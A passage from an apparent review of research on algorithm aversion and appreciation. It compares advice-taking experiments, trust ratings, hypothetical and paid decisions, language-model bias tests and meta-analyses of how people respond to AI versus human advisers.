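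In two of Harvey and De Baets's later experiments, changing the labels on the algorithmic and human forecasts influenced people's choices, which gives some support to this idea. Across studies, the human source may be an "expert", "another participant" or the participant themselves, and the other source may be an "algorithm", a "statistical model" or a "computer". Two studies with the same task and the same measure could therefore disagree because they used different labels. Leffrang and colleagues acknowledge that calling the human adviser an expert may have had an effect of its own in their experiment.

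In another experiment, Harvey and De Baets gave people guidance that showed how accurate the algorithmic and human forecasts were. This guidance could eliminate the effects of feedback. A likely reason is that feedback arrives one outcome at a time, so people have to work out which forecaster is better, and a single large error can easily outweigh several small ones in memory. With the guidance, people can compare the forecasters' overall accuracy directly.

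The guidance result also suggests another explanation for the flood experiment's result. Leffrang and colleagues showed participants the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods alongside each piece of advice, whereas participants in the 2015 experiments had to judge the model from a run of individual results. Participants in the flood experiment who had just lost money by following the algorithm could therefore see that its record was good, which may be why the bad advice did not turn them against it. If so, the advice-taking measure explains less of the result.

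### Preferences that did not predict use

Himmelstein and Budescu ran two studies in which people forecast geopolitical events. Participants said they preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics. In the second study they could also name a hybrid of human and algorithmic forecasts, which they preferred to either source alone in both domains.

Despite these preferences, the source of the advice made no detectable difference to how persuasive it was in either domain. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a government will fall this year, and then sees a forecast of 60%. Based on the stated preferences, we would expect this person to move further toward 60% if the forecast came from a human, because the question is political. Instead, people's decision to revise depended mainly on the gap between the two forecasts (40 percentage points in this example)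 and on the adviser's confidence relative to their own.

*Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* (Himmelstein, 2022) summarises three studies and adds that participants revised their forecasts only about half the time. The advice under every label came from the pooled judgments of many people, and on average it would have made participants' forecasts more accurate. If the researchers had offered only advice labelled as algorithmic, they might have mistaken the refusals for algorithm aversion. Including all three sources showed that participants were neglecting good advice in general, much like the national security experts in the 2019 experiments.

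Prahl and Van Swol's work shows a similar gap between opinion and use. Participants in their 2017 experiment said they had much more in common with human advisers than with automated ones, despite having no relationship with either, but they did not make more use of human advice overall. *Out with the humans, in with the machines?* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2021) reported a later experiment in which people rated human advisers as more expert and more useful.

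People's preferences between advisers follow some regular patterns, which is some evidence that they are real and not just produced when a researcher asks. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), for instance, people who were more willing to take risks were more likely to prefer an algorithmic or combined method over an expert's. Better evidence comes from the third study in Himmelstein's summary, in which people chose to see hybrid advice more often than purely human or purely algorithmic advice, even when looking at it reduced the bonus they could earn.

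That study also raised the possibility that people might ignore the source of advice that simply appears on the screen but pay attention to it when they have chosen the adviser. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) tested this in two geopolitical forecasting experiments. Participants had to request advice from the adviser they preferred before deciding whether to revise their forecasts. They again tended to choose hybrid advisers when these were available, but how they revised did not depend on which source they had chosen. Hybrid advice also did not make them more accurate, although Himmelstein had predicted in 2022 that its availability would.

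When people were charged for the advice, they asked for it more selectively, and their accuracy improved more when they did ask. This suggests that people consult an adviser more carefully when they have to pay, whatever the source of the advice.

A weakness of the requested-advice experiments is that people chose the source of their advice. If everyone receives advice from the source they like best, one would expect equal revision across sources even if preference has a strong effect, since a person who likes algorithms and gets advice from one may revise as much as a person who likes humans and gets advice from one. To find out whether preference affects use, researchers also have to observe people who receive advice from a source they like less. Himmelstein and Budescu could do this in 2023 because they offered advice without letting people choose its source.

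Their design also avoids the main problem with comparing the 2015 and 2019 papers, because the preferences and the revisions came from the same people. These participants had clear preferences but gave all the sources about the same weight, so the design does not show a reversal. The studies show that someone's stated preference poorly predicts how they will use the advice. Noisy measurement could also weaken the link between preference and use, and failing to detect an effect of the source does not prove that there was none.

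### An effect hidden in the average

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, later reanalysed their own geopolitical forecasting data with Himmelstein's two-stage model, which separates the decision to decline, adopt or compromise from the choice of how far to compromise. (The reanalysis carries an earlier date than the journal version of the original studies.) For forecasts with a long time horizon, they found algorithm appreciation in the first stage that they had previously missed. Even this effect did not match people's stated preferences, because it depended on the time horizon, while the preferences depended on the subject.

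The same reanalysis found that in the experiments by Logg and colleagues, too, the algorithm label affected whether people took the advice but not how far they moved when they compromised. Both laypeople and experts were more likely to adopt advice outright if it came from an algorithm. This somewhat revises the impression that the national security experts were indifferent to the source, which was based on their low average weights. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) reached a similar conclusion with its own advice-taking task. The source affected how likely people were to use the advice, but those who used it treated human and AI advice much the same.

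These results suggest that the two kinds of measure are a little more alike, because deciding whether to take any notice of an adviser is itself a kind of choice. The average WOA combines that choice with a calculation in which the source seems to matter little, and the mix varies between studies. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 advice-taking studies. They found that people compromised more often than they declined or adopted the advice, but that in some studies they declined more often than they compromised. An effect of the source on whether people take any notice of the advice may therefore be clear in one study's average WOA and undetectable in another's.

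### When nobody asks for a first estimate

All of these advice-taking results come from people who had already committed to an answer, because the task requires a first estimate. In *The Effect of Explicit Prior Judgment Elicitation on Belief Change*, Himmelstein and Budescu examined whether that requirement affects how people use the advice. Without a first estimate, a researcher has no baseline for measuring change, so Himmelstein and Budescu treated the unasked estimates as missing data and filled them in statistically to estimate how far people had moved.

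In a task about calories, people were more willing to consider advice, and gave it more weight, if they had not first stated their own estimate. A standard advice-taking study of the same question, which asks for a first estimate, would therefore understate how much advice influences someone who sees it before making one. In a probability forecasting task, which is closer to the geopolitical studies, not asking for a first estimate instead led to a hidden confirmation bias (a tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes) and made people's forecasts less accurate.

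## What people say about AI and what they do when the answer counts

Participants in Himmelstein and Budescu's study said which advisers they preferred, but then gave every adviser's forecasts about the same weight. Their stated preferences had no consequences for them. Many well-known findings of algorithm aversion also come from questions without consequences, which ask people to rate their trust or imagine a situation. If people respond differently when their own money or health depends on the answer, some of the conflict between studies may come from comparing imagined decisions with real ones.

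### Trust ratings across 26 tasks

In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) asked people to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust an algorithm or a human expert with each of 26 tasks. The tasks ranged from piloting a plane and diagnosing a disease to recommending a gift and composing a song. Some participants rated the algorithm and others the human, a design psychologists call separate evaluation. In joint evaluation, each participant would judge the two side by side. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) reports that people trusted the human more in 77% of the tasks (20 of 26).

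According to *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024), a law review article, people strongly preferred humans for recommending romantic partners, writing news articles and composing songs, but preferred algorithms for driving directions, data analysis and weather forecasts. Participants also rated how objective each task was, and were more likely to favour the human for tasks they considered more subjective. The 77% therefore depends partly on which tasks the researchers included. If they had asked only about directions, data and weather, the same people using the same scale would have shown algorithm appreciation.

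Castelo and colleagues also counted clicks on online advertisements in two field studies with more than 56,000 people. Advertisements for algorithms again did worse when the task was subjective, and better when the researchers presented the task as more objective. The difference between tasks therefore appears in behavior as well as in survey answers. But a click shows only some interest in a service. A person can click on an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice without ever following the advice.

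### Logg and Schlund's explanation

Ratings like these seem to contradict the advice-taking experiments of Logg and colleagues, which found algorithm appreciation. Logg and Schlund (2024) offer an explanation in the working paper *A Simple Explanation Reconciles "Algorithm Aversion" and "Algorithm Appreciation": Hypotheticals vs. Real Judgments*. Put simply, they propose that people show aversion to algorithms when they imagine a decision and appreciation when they make one.

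*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* describes the working paper's evidence more cautiously. Across a variety of scenarios, people making actual judgments used algorithmic advice "more consistently" than people responding to hypotheticals. This wording leaves open the possibility that hypothetical answers sometimes favour the algorithm too. The article gives the example of an official deciding whether to use an algorithm to screen travellers for security risks. People might say in a survey that they prefer human judgment, but an official with an accurate tool might not reject it.

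The explanation fits the contrast between Castelo's ratings and Logg's experiments, but those studies differ in other ways. A person rating trust in "an algorithm" that diagnoses diseases has no case to decide and no specific algorithm in mind. In an advice-taking task, the same person has a question to answer, a first guess that may be wrong and a specific number that might improve it. Any of these differences could make the algorithm more attractive, even if no prize depended on the answer.

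Dietvorst and colleagues found the opposite of what Logg and Schlund's explanation predicts. Most participants who had seen the model make mistakes bet their bonus on the human, and in one study they did so even though they rated the model higher.

The explanation fits the paid choices fairly well if it is limited to people who have not seen the algorithm err, because they did not favour the human. But it would no longer be simple, since errors would account for part of the conflict. The explanation could instead count only advice taking as a "real judgment". It would then be about the difference between choosing a forecaster and using an estimate, and whether the decision had real consequences would no longer matter.

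Research on other subjects also gives some reason to doubt that imagined and real decisions regularly point in opposite directions. *Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (2025) took five field studies of nudges (small changes to how people encounter a choice) and designed four styles of imagined scenario to approximate each one. The scenarios tended to get the direction of an effect right but not its size. This evidence is only indirect, because nudges are not AI advisers and the effect of a nudge is not the same as a preference between two advisers.

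### Imagined choices without aversion

Hypothetical questions do not always produce aversion to algorithms. In *Do People Like Algorithms?*, Sunstein and Reisch (2023) asked people to imagine choosing between a human and an algorithm in diverse settings. People were about equally divided when they had no information about either. Many more chose the algorithm after reading a very brief account of the data it relied on. A brief account of the human's experience, on its own, moved people towards the human, though less strongly. Sunstein and Reisch call these findings highly preliminary, but they found the same even split in a later article, *In Praise of Computation*. Information again moved a significant number of people towards the algorithm, while a significant number did not move at all.

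The size of the shift suggests that people fill in missing details for themselves. Someone choosing between "a doctor" and "an algorithm" may picture an excellent doctor and a crude program, or an overworked doctor and a program trained on millions of scans. The answer then reflects these assumptions as well as the person's attitude. The people whose answers did not change are more likely to have a real like or dislike of algorithms, and there were some of each.

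Surveys that supply more detail also find little general aversion to algorithms. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* reports on surveys in which people chose between human and algorithmic decision-makers in everyday scenarios. They based their choices mostly on cost, accuracy and speed, and chose algorithms far more often than academic and media commentary would suggest. They also tended to stay with whichever option they had at the start. By contrast, *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law journal article, cites a 2018 Pew Research Center survey of Americans' attitudes, which concluded that "the public is frequently skeptical of these tools". Both results are hypothetical, so something else must explain the difference, such as the detail in the questions.

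Imagined stakes can also have the opposite effect from the one Logg and Schlund expect real stakes to have. In the surveys Brookings describes, people wanted a person involved when the stakes increased. *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion* found that people rejected algorithms more often when an error would have serious consequences. A decision can "count" because the scenario describes something grave or because the participant stands to gain or lose. Most laboratory studies with real payments cover only personal gain or loss, with a bonus of a dollar or so, whereas a patient choosing a diagnosis faces both kinds of stakes.

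### The dispute over medical AI

In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues listed reasons that earlier writers had given for people's dislike of algorithms, including a belief that algorithms cannot properly consider the individual. They noted that nobody had evidence showing which reasons mattered. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge tested the belief about individuals and found that patients resist medical AI partly because they worry that it will overlook what is unique about them.

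Many of their studies used imagined medical decisions, but in one they offered students a real assessment of their stress levels. Fewer students signed up when a computer would make the diagnosis than when a physician would. This is a second difficulty for Logg and Schlund's explanation, because the students were deciding about a real service for themselves and had not watched the computer make mistakes.

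Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) replied in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, a commentary whose full title adds the condition that the AI is better. Longoni and colleagues answered that resistance to AI is one attribute in a compensatory decision, where strengths can make up for weaknesses. A patient can dislike automation and still accept it for a more accurate diagnosis. In a second commentary, Pezzo and Beckstead objected that researchers too often present algorithm aversion as if nothing could outweigh it.

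By this point the two sides agreed on more than you would guess from their papers' titles. Suppose a patient prefers a doctor to an AI unless the AI is more than 5 percentage points more accurate. This patient would choose a doctor who is right 85% of the time over an AI that is right 88% of the time, but would choose the AI if it were right 95% of the time. A researcher who offered only the first choice could report that patients resist AI even when it is better, and one who offered only the second could report that patients prefer the better provider, even though the patient's preference is the same in both cases.

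To measure that penalty, a researcher has to vary the accuracy of both providers and find the point where people switch. The size of the penalty matters more in practice than whether it exists. With a penalty of 5 points, patients would rarely turn down a much better system, but they could turn down one that is slightly better, and many improvements in diagnosis are slight.

### The same investment, imagined and with money

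*Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) came closer to varying only whether a decision was real. In the first study, 211 people in the United Kingdom imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income in the stock market, with either an algorithm or a human expert deciding how. They saw the two options side by side. Each option promised a profit of 3% or 21%, and either left the final decision to the participant or invested the money automatically. Participants then rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). Across the study, the researchers gave both options the same mix of advantages, so an average away from the midpoint of 4 would indicate a general preference for one of them.

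In the second study, 210 people received £1 to invest. They read similar descriptions, picked the expert or the algorithm, and rated the strength of their preference on the same kind of scale.

| | Imagined investment | £1 investment |
|---|---|---|
| Average preference (4 is neutral) | 3.75 | 4.09 |
| When the algorithm promised 21% | 4.97 | 5.11 |
| When the algorithm promised 3% | 2.57 | 3.07 |
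| Effect of having the final say | Small | None detected |

Neither average differed reliably from 4. The 0.34-point difference between them is in the direction Logg and Schlund's explanation predicts, but chance could easily produce it with samples of this size. The samples also differed in other ways. For example, 73% of the first group were women, compared with half of the second. In both studies, people cared far more about the promised profit than about who would make the decision.

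Real money did seem to change what people thought about control. In the imagined investment, they slightly preferred an adviser that left them the final say, but that preference disappeared when they had £1 to invest. People may overstate how much they value control, or they may reasonably have wanted more control over the imagined sum because it was a tenth of a month's income. Studies that pay participants to make real decisions can involve much smaller stakes than the decisions they are meant to represent.

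The second study also relies partly on what people say rather than on what they do. Its main analysis uses the preference ratings that participants gave after picking an adviser, and these ratings did not affect their payment.

In a third study, 210 people made another imagined choice, this time between a human and an algorithm to find them a date. The average was 3.5, a slight but reliable preference for the human, which fits Castelo's finding about subjective tasks. When both matchmakers gave participants the same amount of control, the average was about 3.1, but when only the algorithm let them make the final decision, it rose to 5.55, a preference for the algorithm. Control mattered more than the accuracy of the match. Schaap and colleagues did not run a version with real dates, so people may express the preference for a human matchmaker only in imagined choices.

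### Paid verdicts on economists and chatbots

Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, paid people to judge answers instead of asking which source they preferred. The 349 participants in the United Kingdom read five multiple-choice economics questions, each with one answer selected, and marked each selected answer correct or incorrect. They earned 50 pence for each accurate judgment. One group read that the answers came from human economists, another read that they came from AI chatbots, and a control group got no information about the source. All three groups saw the same answers, and three of the five were correct.

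About half the participants got questions with a clear mathematical answer, and the rest got policy questions, such as whether a rent freeze would ease a city's housing crisis. Antoniou expected aversion mainly on the policy questions, because people who cannot easily check an answer have to rely more on their beliefs about who gave it.

Antoniou subtracted the number of answers each participant marked incorrect from the number they marked correct, so scores could range from −5 to 5. The economists' answers scored 0.26 higher than the chatbots' on the policy questions and 0.12 lower on the mathematical ones, but both differences could be due to chance. Antoniou warns that the experiment had only about a 52% chance of detecting a small-to-moderate effect. It can still rule out a large one. Changing one verdict moves the score by 2, and the margin of error on the policy questions allows economists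 an advantage of at most about half a verdict in five.

On the mathematical questions, answers with a named source scored at least a point higher than the same answers without one, whether the source was an economist or a chatbot. Participants apparently took either label as a reason to believe the answer. Antoniou suggests that economists may not be trusted much, in which case chatbots might have scored worse compared with a more respected profession.

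These verdicts support only part of Logg and Schlund's explanation. People whose pay depended on their judgment showed neither algorithm aversion nor algorithm appreciation. They may have had less reason to favour the algorithm than people taking advice do, because they were checking someone else's answer instead of improving their own.

Antoniou also tested whether trust ratings predicted the verdicts. After marking the answers, participants rated their trust in an algorithm or a human for six tasks, in the style of Castelo and colleagues. They also answered a general question about how much they trusted algorithms to make accurate decisions. Among those who had judged chatbot answers, each additional point on the five-point general question was associated with a score 0.59 higher, while the average of the six task ratings did not reliably predict the score. This does not show that one general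 question works better than six specific ones, because the two measures were fairly closely related and Antoniou did not test the difference between them. Even the general question accounted for only about 4% of the variation in scores, and participants may have based their answer to it partly on how convincing they had just found the chatbots.

### Language models that rated humans higher and bet on algorithms

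Bo and colleagues gave both kinds of question to eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in mid-2024. They caution that the results describe patterns in the text the models generate and do not imply that the models have preferences.

In the first part, the models rated a human expert and an algorithm from 1 to 100 on Castelo's 26 tasks and one task from the 2015 experiments. All eight models gave the human expert the higher average rating, by 5 to 31 points. In the second part, the models received ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, and had to bet $100 on one of the two. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human had the better record in half of the trials, so a model that went by the record would have bet on the human half the time.

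The models bet on the algorithm in about 70% of trials that involved predicting student performance or reoffending. The imbalance was smallest for heart disease, where they chose the algorithm 53% of the time and the cardiologist 35%, with no clear choice in the rest. Even when the human had the better record, the smaller model in each family bet on the algorithm about 68% of the time. The larger models made this mistake much less often. When the researchers labelled both predictors as algorithms, the models as a group showed no consistent preference, so the labels probably caused the imbalance.

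Six of the eight models favoured the human in their ratings and the algorithm in their bets. This resembles the split that Logg and Schlund describe in people, but consequences cannot have caused it, because a language model does not gain or lose $100. The bets had a different format from the ratings, and the models saw a record of performance only before betting. Many human studies of ratings differ from human studies of decisions in the same two ways. The result shows that ratings and bets can conflict even when neither has consequences, though it does not show that format and information explain the human findings.

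The language models also matched people fairly well in their ratings but not in their bets. Their ratings tended to favour the expert most on the tasks where Castelo's participants had done so. But people in the 2015 experiments who had seen the algorithm err tended to bet on a worse human, whereas many of the language models bet on a worse algorithm.

Bo and colleagues repeated both parts in January 2026 with six newer models from the same companies. The average ratings of experts and algorithms were nearly equal, and the only reliable difference, for GPT-5, favoured the algorithm. The newer models were also much better at betting on the predictor with the stronger record, though they may still have leaned slightly towards the algorithm. Their ratings favoured the algorithm more than their bets did, the reverse of the 2024 pattern. The researchers suggest that the newer models may reason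 better or may have been trained on text more favourable to AI, but they could not identify the cause. A researcher using language models in place of human participants would have reached opposite conclusions in 2024 and 2026 about whether ratings or bets favour algorithms more.

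## What pooled studies show about the choice of measure

Single studies disagree about whether people's behaviour towards AI is more favourable than their opinions of it. A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, so it can compare far more ratings and decisions than any one experiment. Recent meta-analyses agree that people on average respond slightly less favourably to AI than to humans, but they disagree about whether people favour AI more in their opinions or in their behaviour.

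### How a meta-analysis compares measures

Studies use different scales, so researchers first convert each result to a common unit, usually Cohen's d:

d = (average response to the AI − average response to the human) / standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how much responses vary from person to person. If people rate an AI 4.7 and a human 5.0 on a seven-point scale, and the standard deviation is 1.5, d is −0.2. A positive d would mean they favoured the AI.

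The researchers then average the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. To find out whether the type of measure matters, they fit an equation such as

d = a + b × behaviour

where "behaviour" is 1 if a result records what people did and 0 if it records what they thought. The average for opinions is a, and b is the difference between behaviour and opinions.

Researchers can randomly assign people to an AI or a human within an experiment, but nobody randomly assigns measures to studies. A study of sales forecasts can record how far people move towards a forecast and pay them for accuracy, while a study of AI judges will probably have to ask for opinions. The difference b therefore also reflects the task, the payment and anything else that tends to go with one type of measure. Researchers can add these features to the equation only if they have recorded them for every study.

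Adjusting for other features of the studies can change how attitudes and behaviour compare. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, pooled 287 results from 136 studies with about 119,000 participants. The average d was −0.12 for attitudes and −0.17 for behaviour, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After they adjusted for 21 other features, behaviour was 0.27 less favourable to AI than attitudes, a difference too large to put down to chance.

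Payment may be part of the reason. In the same analysis, rewarding participants for performance raised acceptance of AI by 0.36. If studies of behaviour pay participants more often than studies of attitudes do, payment would hide the difference between the two in the simple averages. A paid study of behaviour would show acceptance 0.09 higher than an unpaid study of attitudes, even though behaviour is less favourable to AI than attitudes are when payment is the same.

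These results complicate Logg and Schlund's proposal that people reject algorithms in imagined decisions and use them in real ones. Paying people and recording their behaviour both make a decision more real, but here they had opposite effects. The data are of little use for understanding decisions outside the laboratory, because only seven of the 287 results came from real-world settings.

### When opinions favour AI more than behaviour does

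*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Qin and colleagues, pools 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The studies include the 2015 and 2019 papers on aversion and appreciation, as well as Castelo's trust ratings. Qin and colleagues propose that people favour AI only if they see it as more capable than a human at the task and see no need to tailor the decision to the individual. The average d was 0.27 when both conditions held and −0.50 otherwise.

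A group of coders, not the original participants, rated each context for capability and personalisation, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the research. Tasks that met both conditions included predicting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting.

Appreciation was stronger for attitudes than for behaviour, which contradicts the idea that people say they distrust AI but act as if they trust it. Appreciation was also stronger when each participant dealt with only the AI or only the human. Qin and colleagues found stronger aversion in countries with high education and internet use, but they do not list the type of outcome, attitude or behaviour, among the factors that strengthened it. The difference between attitudes and behaviour may therefore be limited to contexts that already favour AI.

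*The Human Superiority Effect in Advice Taking*, a meta-analysis by Jin, Yang and colleagues, separates bystanders, who evaluate what an AI or a human has produced, from decision-makers, who must decide whether to accept a recommendation. Decision-makers generally preferred human advice, but the difference between human and AI content was not significant among bystanders. The American Marketing Association's summary of the article, *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, gives the example of health plans. People were more likely to adopt a plan that a human recommended, but they rated AI-generated plans just as highly when they did not have to act on them.

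Besides differing in whether they have to act, bystanders and decision-makers may judge different qualities of the same advice. A bystander might judge how well a health plan is written, while a decision-maker also has to consider whether it suits them. The preference for human advice was also weaker when the decision felt remote, for example because it had little personal relevance. A laboratory task about strangers or distant events might therefore understate how much people prefer human advice about their own lives.

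### Feelings, judgments and behaviour

"Attitude" covers both how people feel about an AI and how good they think it is. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, kept the two apart. They pooled 440 results from 172 studies with 76,142 participants and found an average d of −0.21. *Descriptive Statistics*, the published output of their analysis, breaks the average down by type of response and year of publication:

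| Publication year | Judgments, such as competence | Feelings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.40 | −0.72 | No estimate |
| 2015–2019 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| 2020–2023 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |
| All years | −0.11 | −0.31 | −0.22 |

When all years are combined, trust is highest in people's judgments, lower in their behaviour and lowest in their feelings. A researcher who asks people how comfortable they are with an AI could therefore conclude that they act with more trust than they express, while one who asks how competent the AI is could conclude that they act with less. The difference between feelings and behaviour could be due to chance, but the difference between feelings and judgments probably is not.

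In the most recent period, people judged AI about as favourably as humans but still behaved slightly less favourably towards it. The improvement over time is clearest for judgments. The estimates for the years before 2010 are much less reliable because they rest on only 14 results. The newest studies date from 2023, so the pooled data provide little evidence about people who have since become used to AI chatbots.

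Zehnle and colleagues conclude that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic, and that it is often an artefact of how researchers study it. Their comparisons of individual features of realism give this limited support. The average effect was closer to zero in results that recorded actual behaviour (−0.14, against −0.23 for the rest) and in studies that tied participants' rewards to their answers (−0.16, against −0.22). But it was slightly more negative in field studies (−0.25, against −0.21) and in studies that used more than a written description of the AI (−0.26, against −0.20). None of these differences was statistically significant. Realism may matter when several of these features occur together, but these comparisons are weak evidence that aversion would disappear in real use.

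The effects also differ greatly between studies around this average. According to *Descriptive Statistics*, a new study's true effect could plausibly fall between −1.20, a strong preference for humans, and 0.78, a strong preference for AI.

### The best evidence for distrust in words and trust in action

The simple story gets its strongest support from Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*. They pooled 943 results from 327 studies of how customers respond to robots, chatbots and algorithms that do the work of employees. They report correlations (r), which for small effects are about half the size of d. The table gives the averages for responses to the agent itself:

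| What the studies recorded | Results | Average r |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived competence | 88 | −0.14 |
| Appraisals, such as rapport | 154 | −0.19 |
| Intentions | 42 | −0.22 |
| Behaviour | 51 | −0.02 |

People rated automated agents below humans and said they were less willing to use them, but their behaviour towards the two hardly differed. Responses to the company showed a similar pattern, averaging −0.12 for intentions and −0.01 for behaviour. Gelbrich and colleagues conclude that customers may be sceptical of automated agents but treat them much as they treat humans when choosing an agent or buying from one.

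The near-zero average for behaviour is compatible with people treating automated agents and humans equally, but also with a small aversion to the agents. Gelbrich and colleagues regard an automated agent as equivalent to a human if r is −0.1 or higher, and the margin of error for behaviour towards the agent extends just below that threshold, from about −0.12 to 0.07. Still, the standard errors suggest that the gap of 0.20 between intentions and behaviour is too large to be due to chance alone.

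Part of that gap could be due to the kind of agent studied, because half of the results on intentions concerned robots, while 48 of the 51 on behaviour concerned algorithms. However, the gap remains among algorithms alone, where intentions to use them averaged about −0.25 and behaviour was close to zero.

Some of the other negative ratings are poor evidence of distrust. Humanlikeness had the lowest average rating for the three kinds of agent combined (−0.38), and robots alone averaged −0.64 on it. Someone who rates a robot low on humanlikeness is describing it accurately and may still be willing to use it.

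### What counts as behaviour

The meta-analyses disagree partly because they define behaviour differently. Li and colleagues count both the intention to use AI and its actual use as behaviour. Zehnle and colleagues appear to do something similar, since they classify 131 results as behavioural responses but only 67 as measures of actual behaviour. Gelbrich and colleagues treat intentions as a separate category.

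The distinction between intentions and behaviour matters because intentions are much easier to collect. In the data from Gelbrich and colleagues, results on intentions outnumber results on behaviour by 211 to 92. Combining them would have given an average, weighted by number of results, of about −0.10, compared with −0.12 for customers' appraisals, so the gap between what people say and what they do would have almost disappeared. Answers to "would you use this system?" seem to resemble other opinions more than they resemble use.

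The definition cannot explain the whole disagreement. Mixing intentions with behaviour should move the average for behaviour towards the average for opinions, but it should not make behaviour less favourable than opinions, as Li and colleagues found in their adjusted analysis.

Grouping all behaviour together also hides the difference that started the debate. Under Qin and colleagues' definition, behaviour includes both betting on a forecaster, as in the 2015 experiments, and moving towards an algorithm's estimate, as in the 2019 experiments. Comparing attitudes with behaviour therefore cannot show whether choice measures and advice-taking tasks give different results.

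### Task type as a rival explanation

The average d in Qin and colleagues' analysis was 0.77 higher in contexts that met both of their conditions than in the rest. This is almost three times the adjusted difference between attitudes and behaviour that Li and colleagues found. If researchers tend to use different measures for different tasks, differences between the tasks alone could look like an effect of the measure.

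Suppose the measure has no effect, and every study finds a d of 0.27 in contexts that favour AI and −0.50 in others. If 60% of studies of behaviour and 20% of studies of attitudes use contexts that favour AI, the average will be −0.04 for behaviour and −0.35 for attitudes. People would seem to trust AI more in their behaviour than in their stated attitudes, even though the measure made no difference. Swapping the percentages would reverse the pattern.

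Not every way of describing a task predicts appreciation, however. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports that when the researchers replaced one or both of their conditions with how much a task involves logic or emotion, none of the new combinations reliably predicted appreciation. Zehnle and colleagues likewise found little difference between objective tasks (−0.19) and subjective ones (−0.26), although Castelo's participants had been more likely to favour humans for subjective tasks.

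Both original conditions seem to matter. With eight extreme results removed, the average was −0.43 when coders saw AI as more capable but the decision as personal, and −0.47 when they saw the decision as impersonal but AI as less capable. A weakness of this account is that the coders' ratings may partly reflect the preferences they are meant to explain. Coders and participants probably share many beliefs about what AI does well, so it is not surprising that participants tended to prefer AI where coders thought it was more capable.

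Other reviews find that the setting can reverse the preference. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism*, found more aversion in luxury and high-stakes travel, but less aversion or even a preference for AI in standardised hotel services and in very embarrassing situations. Gelbrich and colleagues found that customers responded better to chatbots than to humans in embarrassing situations, such as buying an antifungal treatment, and that algorithms did much better when people wanted something practical than when they wanted pleasure. Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes*, found that customers on average respond less favourably to AI agents. This is not purely a comparison with humans, because they pooled studies in which AI replaced humans with studies in which it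 entered a process that had not used AI before.

Advice-taking tasks have features that tend to favour AI whatever the researcher measures. They leave the final decision to the participant, and in Li and colleagues' adjusted analysis, AI that only gave advice did 0.34 better than AI that carried out the task itself. The human adviser is also often an ordinary person, as in the experiments by Logg and colleagues. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, the average was −0.27 when the human was an expert and 0.01 when the human was not. A researcher could therefore find less aversion with an advice-taking task than with a rating of AI doctors, even if the two measures would agree when used for the same adviser and question.

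The task matters less in research on advice in general. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* found that information about the adviser's quality was the only unique predictor of how much weight people gave to advice, among predictors that also included characteristics of the task and the sample. This fits what Qin and colleagues say about capability, though the meta-analysis did not compare AI with humans.

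Task type also cannot explain reversals within a single task. In the 2015 airline study, people who had seen the model perform rated it above themselves but mostly bet on their own forecasts. That difference must have come from the questions they answered or from what was at stake in their answers.

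## How the same decisions can show both over-trust and under-trust

Two researchers can look at the same decisions and disagree about whether people trusted an AI too much or too little. To call a level of trust too high or too low, a researcher has to compare it with something, and different comparisons can lead to opposite verdicts. (Decisions show only reliance, so a claim about over-trust or under-trust also assumes that people's behaviour reflects their attitude.)

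### How much weight advice deserves

In the main experiments by Logg and colleagues, participants saw the same advice under both labels. The researchers also ran a visual estimation experiment with 671 people in which the algorithm did deserve more weight. Some participants read that the advice came from one person, chosen at random from 314 earlier participants. Others read that it came from an algorithm that used the estimates of all 314. On average, participants showed algorithm appreciation, giving the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the person's advice a weight of 0.24.

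Logg and colleagues then compared these weights with the ones that would have made the final estimates most accurate. A participant who receives a stranger's guess has two guesses of about equal quality. One may be too high and the other too low, so averaging them cancels some of the error, and the ideal weight on the advice is 0.5. An average of 314 guesses has already cancelled most of the individual errors. The participant's own guess is only one more, and it should count no more than any of the others. If all the guesses are equally good and their errors are independent, the ideal weight on an average of n guesses is

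ideal weight = n / (n + 1)

This gives 0.5 for one person and 0.997 for 314 people, which Logg and colleagues treat as 1.0.

| | Algorithm using 314 estimates | One person |
|---|---|---|
| Actual weight | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Ideal weight | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Shortfall | 0.66 | 0.26 |

Participants therefore gave both kinds of advice too little weight, and they underweighted the algorithm's advice more. They preferred the algorithm to the person, but by much less than the difference in quality justified.

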